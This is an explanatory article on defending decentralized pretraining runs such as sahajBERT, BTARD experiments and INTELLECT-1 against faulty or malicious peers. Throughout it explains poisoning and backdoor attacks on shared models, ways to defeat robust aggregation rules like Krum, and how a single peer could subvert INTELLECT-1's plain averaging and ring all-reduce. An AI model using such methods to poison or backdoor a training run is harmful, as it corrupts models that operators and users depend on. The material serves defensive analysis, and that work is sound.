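# Integrity defenses in INTELLECT-1, Psyche and other open pretraining runs

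## Why an open training run needs protection, and what federated learning offered

Decentralized training means training a single machine-learning model on computers that belong to different owners and communicate over the public internet. Since 2021 several groups have pretrained language models this way, starting with a network of random values and training it to predict text. The companies Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have all trained models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. These projects remain small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the frontier models of the time.

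In an ordinary training run, one company controls every machine. In a decentralized run, the operator (the organization that starts the run and writes its software) sends a model to machines it cannot inspect and builds the next version from the results they return. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) points out that any participant can therefore jeopardize the whole run by sending incorrect results, deliberately or by mistake. Integrity defenses are the measures an operator takes against incorrect results. Many of the ideas behind them come from research on federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on data that never leaves the device.

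### How peers train one model together

Most of these runs use data-parallel training, in which each peer (a machine, or a group of machines that one owner runs as a unit) holds a full copy of the model. Each peer draws its own batch of text and measures the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts that text. It then computes a gradient, which lists how the loss responds to a change in each parameter. The peers average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

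Averaging after every batch takes far too long over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. So peers train alone for a while and then send a pseudo-gradient, the difference between their weights at the start and end of the round. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run of 2024, averaged pseudo-gradients after every 100 local steps. Here, "update" means either a gradient or a pseudo-gradient.

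A plain average gives no protection against a bad update. Suppose 14 peers count equally and each normally sends an update of size 1 in the same direction, so the average is 14/14 = 1. If one peer sends an update 14 times the usual size, that update alone adds 14/14 = 1 to the average, as much as all 14 peers normally do together. If it points the opposite way, the average becomes (13 − 14)/14, or about −0.07, which cancels the work of the thirteen honest peers and moves the model slightly backwards. An update of −27 would exactly reverse the normal step. In practice, honest updates point in partly different directions and partly cancel each other, so an outlier has even more influence than in this example.

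Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every fixed weighted sum has this weakness. If the server combines updates V₁ to Vₙ with nonzero weights λ₁ to λₙ, the last peer can force any result U by sending (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ. With 14 equally weighted peers, that is 14U minus the sum of the other 13 updates. The attacker must know those updates to hit U exactly, but can wreck the model without them by sending very large values. Setting the attacker's weight to zero would prevent this, but the operator would first have to identify the attacker.

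### Four kinds of trouble

Crashes and slow links are everyday failures, such as when a machine loses power or a transfer stalls. Software can detect that an update has not arrived, average the ones that have, and let the missing peer copy the current model when it returns. This is ordinary fault tolerance, and a run over the internet needs it.

Unintentional numerical errors are harder to notice because the update still arrives on time and in the right format, so checking that the peer is connected doesn't detect them. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) mentions bits that flip in memory or in transit, and software failures that scramble training labels.

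Free riding becomes attractive once a run pays its contributors. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. A peer may copy another's update and post it as its own before the round closes, or one party may register several times and upload the same update under each name. Even if the copied update is good, the operator has paid for computation that nobody did, and the same work counts more than once in the average.

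An attacker can try to degrade the model generally or to plant a hidden behavior, often called a backdoor. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text model that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is" and otherwise works normally. General degradation shows up in the loss, but a backdoor is harder to find because the defender does not know which prompt to try. In the attack the paper studies, the attacker starts with a private copy of the model that already has the backdoor, then sends the difference between this copy and the shared model, multiplied by a factor that cancels the averaging (14, in a run of 14 equal peers). If the other updates are small, as they are once training has largely converged, the shared model ends up close to the attacker's copy.

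Fault tolerance deals with crashes and slow links. It does not detect wrong numbers, copied work or sabotage, since these arrive as well-formed messages. A separate literature covers Byzantine peers, which may behave arbitrarily through malice or malfunction. It treats numerical errors and sabotage together, on the reasoning that a rule that survives the worst an attacker can send will also survive a flipped bit. It helps much less with free riding, because a copied update looks exactly like an honest one.

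### The protections and their assumptions

In the usual federated setting, one server sends the model to devices, which train it on their own data, and then combines the results. Google has used this method for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard. Sun and colleagues describe ten million phones as a realistic population, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Researchers in this setting mostly trust the server and distrust the devices.

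Nearly all the statistical defenses assume a limit on the share of bad peers. A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many peers, can exceed any such limit. Fourteen honest peers lose their majority as soon as one attacker registers fourteen fake ones. The protection is admission control, in which the operator keeps an allow list of approved participants or makes each identity hard to obtain. Digital signatures, which Gorbunov and colleagues require of every peer, stop an attacker from impersonating an existing participant but not from creating new ones. Their paper adds a heuristic for accepting unknown peers during a run, which works only against attackers with limited computing power. An allow list assumes instead that the operator can tell real organizations apart, and it does not protect against an approved peer with a faulty memory chip.

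Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two such rules. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the peers' values and keeps the middle one. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. In the 14-peer example both give 1, because the hostile −14 is at the end of the list. The trimmed mean needs β to be at least the share of Byzantine peers and less than one half. The median doesn't need an estimate of that share, but it also requires an honest majority.

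Their experiment is useful because the bad machines sent nothing extreme. They spread 60,000 images of handwritten digits over 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Using the median instead raised it to 87.2%, and the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9%.

Yin and colleagues show that with m machines, n examples on each and a Byzantine share α, no algorithm can reduce the error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). Adding honest machines shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only if α falls or each machine has more data. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both coordinate-wise rules also grows with √d, where d is the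 number of parameters, while better estimators avoid that factor. For 10 billion parameters, √d is 100,000. This is a worst-case bound, not a prediction for a real run, but it means that the guarantee is very weak at the size of a language model.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If at most f of n peers are Byzantine, the server gives each update Vᵢ the score

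s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the step for that round. The restriction to near neighbors is there for a reason. If the server picked the update closest to *all* others, two colluding peers could beat it: one sends a remote vector that drags the center of the group away, and the other sends that new center. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so a group of 14 tolerates five bad peers. It also assumes that honest peers sample their data independently from the same source, and that their updates scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. In its basic form it discards the work of every peer but one. (The paper discusses repeating the selection to use more of them.)

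An attacker who knows the Krum rule can design updates to exploit it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack on digit recognition, and it raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 0.10 to 0.90. Krum's formula also favors free riders who submit copied updates, because two identical updates are at distance zero from each other, which lowers the score of both.

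Norm clipping limits the length of an update instead of choosing among updates. With a ceiling M, the server replaces each update Δ by

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

so that short updates pass unchanged and long ones shrink to length M. If M = 1 in the 14-peer example, the hostile update shrinks from 14 to 1 and the average is (13 − 1)/14, about 0.86. The attacker can still push in the wrong direction with a fourteenth of the total weight, round after round. The rule also assumes that the operator knows how long an honest update is, and that length changes during training. Covenant-72B, a run at 72 billion parameters, took its scale from the median norm of the updates.

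Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. One attacker took part in every round, knew the ceiling on update norms, and tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A ceiling of 3 stopped the attack while barely affecting performance on the main task, but a ceiling of 5 was too loose. They also found that backdoors were much less successful when attackers made up less than 1% of users. This finding is more reassuring for a network of ten million phones than for a run of 14 peers, where one participant is 7% of the total.

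Results on language data were weaker. On Reddit comments, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping at 10 still left three backdoors with success rates of roughly 62%, 60% and 70%. Tighter limits can make the model less accurate. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), clipping and added noise strong enough to disable a backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the model's main task.

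An operator with some data of its own can test directly whether an update improves the model. In Zeno the server scores an update u by

score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where x is the current model, f the loss on a small held-out sample, γ the learning rate and ρ the weight of a penalty on large updates. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the others. As long as b is at least the number of faulty peers, one honest peer is enough, so the method can do without the honest majority that the median and Krum need. Xie and colleagues have the server draw the sample only after the updates arrive, which prevents attackers from tailoring an update to it. In their tests with 20 workers on small images, Zeno held up better than the mean, the median and Krum when most of the workers were faulty, with only four images in the scoring sample.

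FLTrust uses the server's data differently. The server trains on a small clean "root dataset" and obtains an update g₀ of its own. Each peer's update gᵢ receives a trust score TSᵢ, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average

g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

In tests by Cao and colleagues, a digit classifier had an error rate of 0.04 with 60% of clients malicious and colluding, the same as under plain averaging without an attack. The root dataset had fewer than 100 examples. The method assumes that these examples are clean and resemble the training data, and that an honest server sees every update. The mathematical guarantee does not carry over to language models, because it covers only loss functions with a single lowest point and the error it permits grows roughly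 with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples.

Held-out scoring does not detect copied work, because a copy of a good update scores as well as the original. It also misses backdoors triggered by a rare phrase, because they hardly change the loss on ordinary text. Gauntlet (Lidin et al., 2025) relies on loss scoring and adds a separate test for copied work.

Redundant computation gives the strongest guarantee of the group. In DRACO (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several peers compute the same gradients and the server takes a majority vote. The resulting model is identical to one trained without attackers. To withstand s bad peers, the scheme needs at least 2s + 1 peers to compute each gradient, and the paper proves that no scheme with the same guarantee can use fewer. To protect against one saboteur, fifteen peers would form five groups of three and do the work of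 five peers. The vote also requires honest machines to return matching results for the same batch.

Random checks work similarly but take less computation. In each step of Gorbunov and colleagues' method, a few randomly chosen peers act as validators and recompute another peer's gradient instead of computing their own. A single attack may go undetected, but the longer an attack continues, the more likely it is that an honest validator will check the attacker. Both methods require the checker to be able to read the training data, which is possible in pretraining on public text but not in federated learning on private phones.

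Secure aggregation has the opposite purpose, which is to protect the participants from the server. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one adds to her update and the other subtracts from his. The masks cancel when the server sums the updates, so it learns only the total. A secret-sharing step lets the server remove the leftover masks when up to a third of the users drop out. The protocol assumes that all users follow it honestly. The masks also hide poisoned updates, so the server cannot clip, compare or score individual updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) tried to combine this privacy with protection against malicious participants. There is little reason to combine them when pretraining on public text, because the updates contain no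 private messages and the operator can inspect them.

### What protection costs

Every one of these measures costs something, in one of three ways.

Some defenses turn peers away. An allow list excludes every volunteer the operator has not vetted, and a strict technical requirement excludes volunteers with slower machines. Zeno and the trimmed mean have a similar effect on a smaller scale, discarding a fixed share of the input each round even if everyone is honest.

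Checking also takes computation that could have gone into training. DRACO at least triples the work. Zeno needs an extra evaluation of the model for every update, and a validator that recomputes a gradient does so instead of producing a new one.

The remaining overhead is time spent waiting. Compute utilization is the share of wall-clock time that peers spend computing rather than waiting for communication. For INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI gives about 38 minutes of computing to 7 minutes of synchronizing, or about 84% utilization. Any check that must finish before averaging starts lengthens the 7 minutes, unless the peers have other work to do in the meantime.

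Model size and slow links make the waiting worse, and they slow some protections much more than others. At one byte per parameter, an update for a 10-billion-parameter model is 10 gigabytes, which takes about 22 minutes to upload at 60 megabits per second. Krum, Zeno and FLTrust, as originally described, all need every full update on one server. With 14 peers, that server receives 140 gigabytes per round, which takes nearly 19 minutes on a one-gigabit line, and each additional peer adds 10 gigabytes. Krum also compares every pair of updates. Fourteen updates form only 91 pairs, which is little work next to training, but a thousand form almost 500,000. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) describes a similar problem in the standard secure aggregation protocol, whose overhead grows with the square of the number of users.

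Large runs avoid the central server by using all-reduce, in which the peers combine their numbers among themselves and all receive the result. In the version that Gorbunov and colleagues use, each peer is responsible for one slice of the parameters. It collects that slice from everyone, averages it and sends the result back, so the traffic per peer stays roughly constant however many join. But no peer holds another peer's complete update, so there is no natural place to run Krum or a held-out test. Other versions pass running totals from peer to peer, which adds even the individual slices together.

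Rules that work on each slice separately, such as the median, can still be used. Gorbunov and colleagues apply a form of clipping to each slice, which takes about as much communication as ordinary all-reduce. Part of the trust once placed in the server now falls on the peers, because whoever averages a slice can also falsify it. To expose a false average, the protocol has peers publish hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data they send, and compare random projections of the results.

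## Volunteer training runs of 2021 and 2022

Three of the four researchers who proposed this protocol also worked on a public training run that relied on an allow list instead. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) describes that run, in which volunteers trained sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. Both papers appeared in June 2021.

### sahajBERT and its access passes

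The organizers came mainly from the Russian company Yandex, Hugging Face (which hosts models and datasets) and several universities. They recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 outside collaborators, who trained the model on free cloud notebooks or their own computers. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, with 15 to 35 active at once for most of the run, and the organizers also used 16 rented cloud machines. The model has only 17 million parameters because its layers share weights. It converged after eight days, 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight data-center GPUs. According to Hugging Face's *Deep Learning over the Internet*, it came close to the state of the art on Bengali tasks.

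The machines exchanged gradients through Hivemind, an open-source library from which later systems such as Pluralis-8B (2026) also derive. Each machine worked at its own pace until the group had processed 4,096 examples, and then they averaged their gradients and took one training step. Faster machines processed more of the examples, so their gradients had more weight in the average.

In experiments with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that at least one participant had network trouble in most training steps. Their software therefore has participants average in small groups, then regroup and average again. Sixteen participants, for example, can start in four groups of four and reach the exact overall average in the second round. A participant that drops out affects only its own group, but wrong numbers from a single participant affect everyone because the second round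 carries them into the other groups.

The paper's defense against malicious peers is the allow list. To join, a volunteer posted a Hugging Face username in a chat channel, and an organizer added it to the list. The volunteer's machine then asked a central server for an access pass. The server had Hugging Face confirm the volunteer's identity, looked up the username on the list, and issued a temporary pass. The pass contained the username, the machine's public key and an expiration date, and the server signed all three.

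Peers attached this pass to every request, along with their own signature, the recipient's public key, the time and a random number. The recipient rejected the request if the pass had expired, a signature did not match, the clocks were too far apart or the random number had appeared before. These checks stop outsiders from taking part and eavesdroppers from replaying recorded messages or posing as listed volunteers.

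These checks do not establish that a gradient is correct, and Diskin and colleagues describe no test for that. Since the peers took a plain average, a volunteer with a valid pass could have dominated a training step by sending a very large gradient. The operator could refuse to renew that volunteer's pass, but only after noticing the problem. The paper reports no attack, but a subtle one could have gone unnoticed because no peer checked another's gradient against the data used to compute it.

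The paper does report a numerical fault in a larger model, sahajBERT-XL. Fourteen volunteers trained its 72.5 million parameters in 22 days, using both GPUs and TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. The two kinds of chip supported different 16-bit number formats, and when each used its own, training consistently diverged, which admission control could not have prevented. The organizers fixed the problem by switching the TPUs to 32-bit numbers.

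### An image model with an open invitation

Much of the same team then ran a public demonstration, inviting their audience to help train a text-to-image model similar to OpenAI's DALL-E (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, *Training Transformers Together*, 2022). The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of its planned schedule. Apart from the authors, 37 volunteers each contributed for at least ten minutes.

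Admission was looser than for sahajBERT. Visitors to the project's website, Training Transformers Together, could join by logging in to Hugging Face with a new or existing account, joining the project's organization through an invitation link, and creating an access token. Membership let the organizers authenticate users and measure their contributions. But the published steps include no personal approval, and anyone can open a second account, so the login did not show that each account belonged to a different person and gave little protection against a Sybil attack.

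In a short passage on security, Borzunov and colleagues explain that participants exchange only tensors (arrays of numbers) and never send code to run on each other's computers, which limits the danger to volunteers. The volunteers still have to trust the organizers, whose notebook they run. A malicious participant could spoil the model with wrong tensors, so the paper advises organizers to authenticate participants "and/or" use aggregation that is robust to outliers, citing Gorbunov and colleagues for the second option.

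The organizers of the demonstration appear to have used only the first option. Their account of the training procedure lists the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and 8-bit gradient compression, and otherwise refers to the method of Diskin and colleagues. It mentions no robust aggregation and reports no attacks. The paper doesn't state that the run used a plain average, but it would be odd for it to list the compression settings and omit a defense it recommends.

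### How BTARD works

The protocol that Borzunov and colleagues cite is BTARD, short for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce. It has no trusted server. It assumes that every peer can read the whole dataset and that fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine. The attackers may collude and know everything except the honest peers' private keys and the internals of the random draw. One training step with n peers goes as follows:

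1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch, so that anyone can later recompute its gradient. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and broadcasts a hash of every slice. This commits the peer to its gradient, since any later change would no longer match the hashes.
2. Each peer sends its first slice to peer 1, its second to peer 2, and so on. The recipient checks the slices against the hashes, combines them with a rule called CenteredClip, broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends out the result.
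3. The peers draw a random number together. Each one broadcasts the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only after all the hashes have arrived. The strings combined give the number, so nobody can steer it by waiting to see what the others chose.
4. The peers use the number to test whether each slice was combined correctly.
5. The same number selects a few validators and the peers they will check. Each validator recomputes one peer's gradient and compares it with the published hashes.

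CenteredClip, which Gorbunov and colleagues took from earlier work by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, starts from a guess v at the center of the updates x₁ to xₙ and improves it repeatedly:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Each update pulls the guess toward itself. Updates within distance τ of the guess count in full, while the pull of more distant ones is capped at τ. A very large τ gives the ordinary mean, and a very small one gives the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

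In the earlier example of 13 honest updates of 1 and a hostile update of −14, with τ = 1 and a first guess of 0, the first round gives (13 − 1)/14, or 0.86, the same as ordinary norm clipping. The second round measures distances from 0.86 instead of 0. The honest updates are now close to the guess and the hostile one is still clipped to a distance of 1, so the guess rises to 0.92, where it settles. An update of −14 million would give the same result. In general, b attackers can shift the result by about τ·b/n in a direction of their choice.

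The test in the fourth step uses the fact that the pulls cancel once the guess has settled:

Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) = 0

Checking this directly would require sending every slice to everyone, so the peers use a random direction defined by the random number. Each peer broadcasts a single figure for how far its pull points in that direction. If the slice is correct, the figures add up to zero. A peer that falsified the slice could pass the check only if an accomplice broadcast a false figure, and the validators check those figures too.

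A validator that finds a mismatch publicly accuses the peer. All the other peers then recompute the gradient. If the accusation is right, they ban the accused peer and any peer that covered for it. If it is wrong, they ban the accuser, which discourages false accusations.

Some violations, such as failing to send a slice to one particular peer, leave no public proof. The victim can have the offender removed without evidence, but must leave as well. Because attackers are in the minority, abusing this rule reduces their share of the peers. If 7 of 16 peers are attackers and one of them uses the rule to remove an honest peer, 6 attackers remain among 14 peers, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

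Clipping limits the damage until a validator catches the attacker. With one validator and 7 attackers among 16 peers, the chance that an honest peer checks a given attacker is about 4% per step (1/16 × 9/15). An attacker who cheats at every step can therefore expect to last a few dozen steps.

This basic protocol starts with a fixed list of peers that can only shrink. Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period so that new peers can join. A new peer computes gradients that the others check but leave out of the average, and it gains trust only after T successful checks. A single missing or invalid hash gets it banned. If an attacker splits one GPU evenly between two identities, each has an honest gradient ready only half the time and survives probation with probability (1/2)^T, or about one in a thousand for T = 10. The attacker therefore does better by running a single identity honestly.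 This addition lacks the convergence proof that the basic protocol has. A banned attacker can also return under a new name by working honestly through another probation.

### Tests with hostile peers

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 16 peers, of which 7 were Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them, usually within 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues tested six types of attack. Some were crude, such as reversing the gradient's sign and multiplying it by 1,000. In the subtlest, called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers agree on a small shift that stays within the normal scatter of honest updates. Earlier research had shown that this attack works against Krum and the trimmed mean.

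With strong clipping (τ = 1) and one validator, the classifier recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", where it needed a second validator. The comparison methods failed against most of the attacks even though they had a trusted server. The coordinate-wise median did not converge even when every peer was honest. Without attacks, strong clipping reduced the final accuracy by 0.6% on average.

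Attackers did not do better by cheating only once in ten steps. They lasted about ten times longer but did less damage at the peak. One validator was enough against all six attacks.

The second experiment is closer to sahajBERT. It pretrained the same type of language model, ALBERT-large, on English Wikipedia text, again with 7 attackers among 16 machines and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model returned to its earlier loss much faster than it could have reached it from scratch. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary averaging. In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators, the honest peers banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps and caught up with the normal learning curve after about 150 steps.

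These language-model results are narrower than those for images. The authors did not test language models against "A Little Is Enough", the attack that had required a second validator in the image experiments, because the attackers would need an extra round of all-reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across real machines. The 64-machine test covers two attacks with one run each. The authors simulated all the attackers on machines they controlled, and the experiments measure recovery from general degradation, not resistance to a hidden backdoor.

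CenteredClip added little overhead. A full training step of ALBERT-large took 28.56 seconds on average with 16 machines, while ten iterations of CenteredClip took 0.60 seconds on a CPU and 0.06 seconds on a GPU. Gorbunov and colleagues put the worst case at less than 3% of the step time in normal operation and less than 4% during an attack, when CenteredClip needs more iterations. Recomputation adds more overhead, since one validator among 16 peers uses a sixteenth of the total computing power and two use an eighth.

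The extra traffic does not depend on the size of the model. Each peer transfers data on the order of d + n², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of peers, compared with d for ordinary all-reduce. For 64 peers, n² is 4,096, which is negligible next to millions of parameters.

### Why the public runs relied on access lists

There is no evidence that BTARD ever protected a public run. The "actual large-scale training runs" that Gorbunov and colleagues mention among their tests are ALBERT experiments on their own machines. They published the code in its own repository. Hivemind's *Quick Start* teaches users to train a small network by averaging weights. The library's project description, as reproduced on SourceForge, lists tolerance of unresponsive nodes and decentralized averaging among its main features, but no defense against malicious peers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized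 Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) likewise describes Hivemind as fault tolerant, volunteer based and without incentives to participate. Someone may have combined BTARD with Hivemind privately, but the organizers of the two volunteer runs don't report doing so.

Overhead is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the project could have spared a few percent of the step time and a sixteenth of the computation. Diskin and colleagues say they chose an allow list because they wanted only people "motivated by the final result of the model" to join. That was a reasonable choice for forty people recruited largely from one language community. A volunteer could gain only a higher place on a leaderboard by faking work, and the list was far simpler to build than BTARD.

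BTARD also has requirements that a volunteer run would have struggled to meet, the most serious being exact reproducibility. A validator compares hashes, and a difference in the last digit of one number changes the hash. All 16 machines in the ALBERT experiment had the same model of GPU, but the sahajBERT volunteers used many different devices. Different chips often round the same calculation slightly differently, so a validator could accuse an honest peer, and the rest of the group, recomputing on their own hardware, might not agree on whom to ban.

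The volunteers' batches were not reproducible either. In the sahajBERT run, each device downloaded the data in its own random order and processed as many examples as it had time for, whereas BTARD uses a public seed to fix every batch. The organizers would have had to record which examples went into each gradient before anyone could recheck it.

Unreliable connections are also a problem for BTARD, which treats a peer that misses a deadline as a violator and removes it along with the peer that reported it. This rule suits a fixed group of rented servers, but in a volunteer run where someone has network trouble in most steps, it could remove two honest participants at a time.

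The organizers could have avoided some of these problems by choosing the batches in advance and allowing longer deadlines, though this would have meant more waiting. They could also have told validators to accept small numerical differences instead of requiring identical hashes. But an attacker could then have introduced an error just below the permitted difference in every step without any validator reporting it.

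## INTELLECT-1 in 2024: selected providers and recovery from faults

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on machines that all used the same type of GPU, which removed one obstacle to rechecking work. Even so, Prime Intellect reports no checks on the updates that peers sent. Its engineers concentrated on keeping the run going when machines and connections failed.

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a 10-billion-parameter model, about 140 times the size of sahajBERT-XL. Prime Intellect trained it on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Thirty compute providers contributed, but no more than 14 peers took part at once. Each peer was a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs, so the run used at most 112 GPUs at a time. The servers were in up to eight data centers in North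 America, Europe and Asia.

### Who could join

*INTELLECT–1*, Prime Intellect's launch announcement, invited "anyone" to contribute computing power through the company's platform, a marketplace for rented GPUs. According to the instructions in *Rent & Contribute Compute*, the contributor selected a ready-made INTELLECT-1 software image, rented a server with eight H100s and waited for it to install the software and join the run. People who wanted to use their own hardware could only sign up for news, because that option was "coming soon".

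Neither document mentions personal approval, and neither does the software's description of 17 October 2024, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *prime*. Its settings for a joining machine include a central server's address and port and an identifier for the machine, but no password or access pass like the one sahajBERT required.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) nevertheless puts INTELLECT-1 among the closed runs, calling it "permissioned" and listing its participants as whitelisted (on an allow list). The contributors' names fit this description only partly. The model's download page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), credits 28 names. Six are organizations, such as Hugging Face, the research firm SemiAnalysis and Prime Intellect. Most of the others are online handles, such as mev_pete, primeprimeint1234 and washout_segment_0b.

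A contributor who used a handle could still have been approved, since the company may have known who they were. Vincent Weisser, one of the founders, said in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the contributors had donated their computing power and were "more like friends and sponsors". He added that some people from the internet had joined too.

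Prime Intellect most likely controlled admission through its platform and private network, and may never have kept a formal list. The company chose which machines it offered for rent and supplied the software they ran. It could presumably refuse or remove anyone, but it published no rule for doing so. In *INTELLECT-2*, a 2025 run, the company did verify work from outside machines. It wrote in the announcement that verification "allows us to truly open up participation", which suggests that it did not consider INTELLECT-1 fully open.

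This arrangement gave some protection against careless volunteers and incompatible hardware, but less against a determined attacker, because a person who rents a server usually has full control of it and can change the software after installation. Renting a server was also inexpensive. At the time of the interview, Prime Intellect's site offered the H200, a newer GPU than the H100, for $1.49 an hour. A server with eight would have cost about $12 an hour, or roughly $9 for one round of training. H100 prices during the run may have been different, but even at three times this rate a round would have cost less than $30.

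### What one peer could do to the model

INTELLECT-1 used a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind had tested on models of up to 400 million parameters. At the start of round t, every peer has the same weights θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Each of the k peers takes 100 training steps on its own share of the text and ends with different weights θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾. The peers then average their pseudo-gradients:

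Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/k) Σ (θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Each peer feeds this average into a second, outer optimizer, which produces the weights for the next round. The outer optimizer uses momentum, so it adds a fading share of earlier averages to the current one. Momentum smooths out differences between rounds, but it also means a bad update continues to push the model in the wrong direction in later rounds.

The formula is a plain mean, so a single oversized update can cancel the work of all the other peers, as in the earlier example with 14 peers. The run began with only four peers, each with a quarter of the weight. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no limit on update size, no test on held-out text and no repetition of another peer's work.

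The peers calculated the mean with a ring all-reduce, which created another weakness. In this method, the peers form a circle and divide their updates into slices. For each slice, the first peer sends its values to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the running total on. When the total includes every peer's values, it goes around the ring again so that every peer can copy it. A dishonest peer could therefore send a false update of its own and also replace the running total it received, erasing the contributions of all the peers before it. The INTELLECT-1 report describes nothing like BTARD's test for false averages.

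The peers clipped their updates only as part of compressing them. To reduce traffic, each peer converted its 32-bit numbers to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. For each tensor, the software calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and divided the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal intervals. It then replaced each number with the average of the numbers in its interval and moved any number outside the range to the edge. Jaghouar and colleagues write that this "effectively handles outliers", meaning unusual numbers within one tensor.

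This clipping does not protect against an outlying *update*, because the range comes from the update itself. Suppose the numbers in an honest update have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The range is then ±0.006. If an attacker multiplies every number by −14, the standard deviation rises to 0.014 and the range widens to ±0.084. The same few numbers are clipped as before, and the rest pass at full size.

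Even a single corrupted number can survive the clipping. In a tensor of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers (about 16.8 million), a flipped bit might turn one number into a huge value X. That value alone raises the standard deviation to about X/4,096, so the software clips it to 6X/4,096, or roughly X/683. If X is a billion, the clipped value is still almost 1.5 million. The intervals also become so wide that all the normal numbers fall into the same one, and the tensor loses the information it should have carried. To work as a defense, the clipping would need a scale that the sender does not control, such as a fixed ceiling or the median size of all the peers' updates.

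Jaghouar and colleagues report no attack, and their loss curve falls steadily. A crude attack would probably have caused a jump in it, and Prime Intellect could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). But a backdoor or a slight loss of quality would hardly change the curve, so it cannot show that every update was honest.

The finished model doesn't settle the question either. Johannes Hagemann, the other founder, said in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the company could not afford a conventional training run of the same size for comparison. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, between Meta's LLaMA-7B at 35.1 and LLaMA-13B at 46.9, both of which had also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, it scored 72.3, below both. Differences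 in data and training could easily explain these scores, so the scores are not evidence of tampering, but those differences could also hide a small amount of damage.

As in the sahajBERT run, contributors had little to gain by faking their work. A free rider who rented eight H100s and sent zeros would have paid almost as much as an honest contributor and gained only a place on a public dashboard. That could change in later runs, since Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* lists "new economic incentives" among its next steps.

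### Keeping the run going

Prime Intellect wrote its own training software, PRIME, because standard tools assume a fixed group of machines in one building. Those tools typically crash and have to start again if a machine leaves. PRIME can change the size of the group during a run, and most of its protective features support this.

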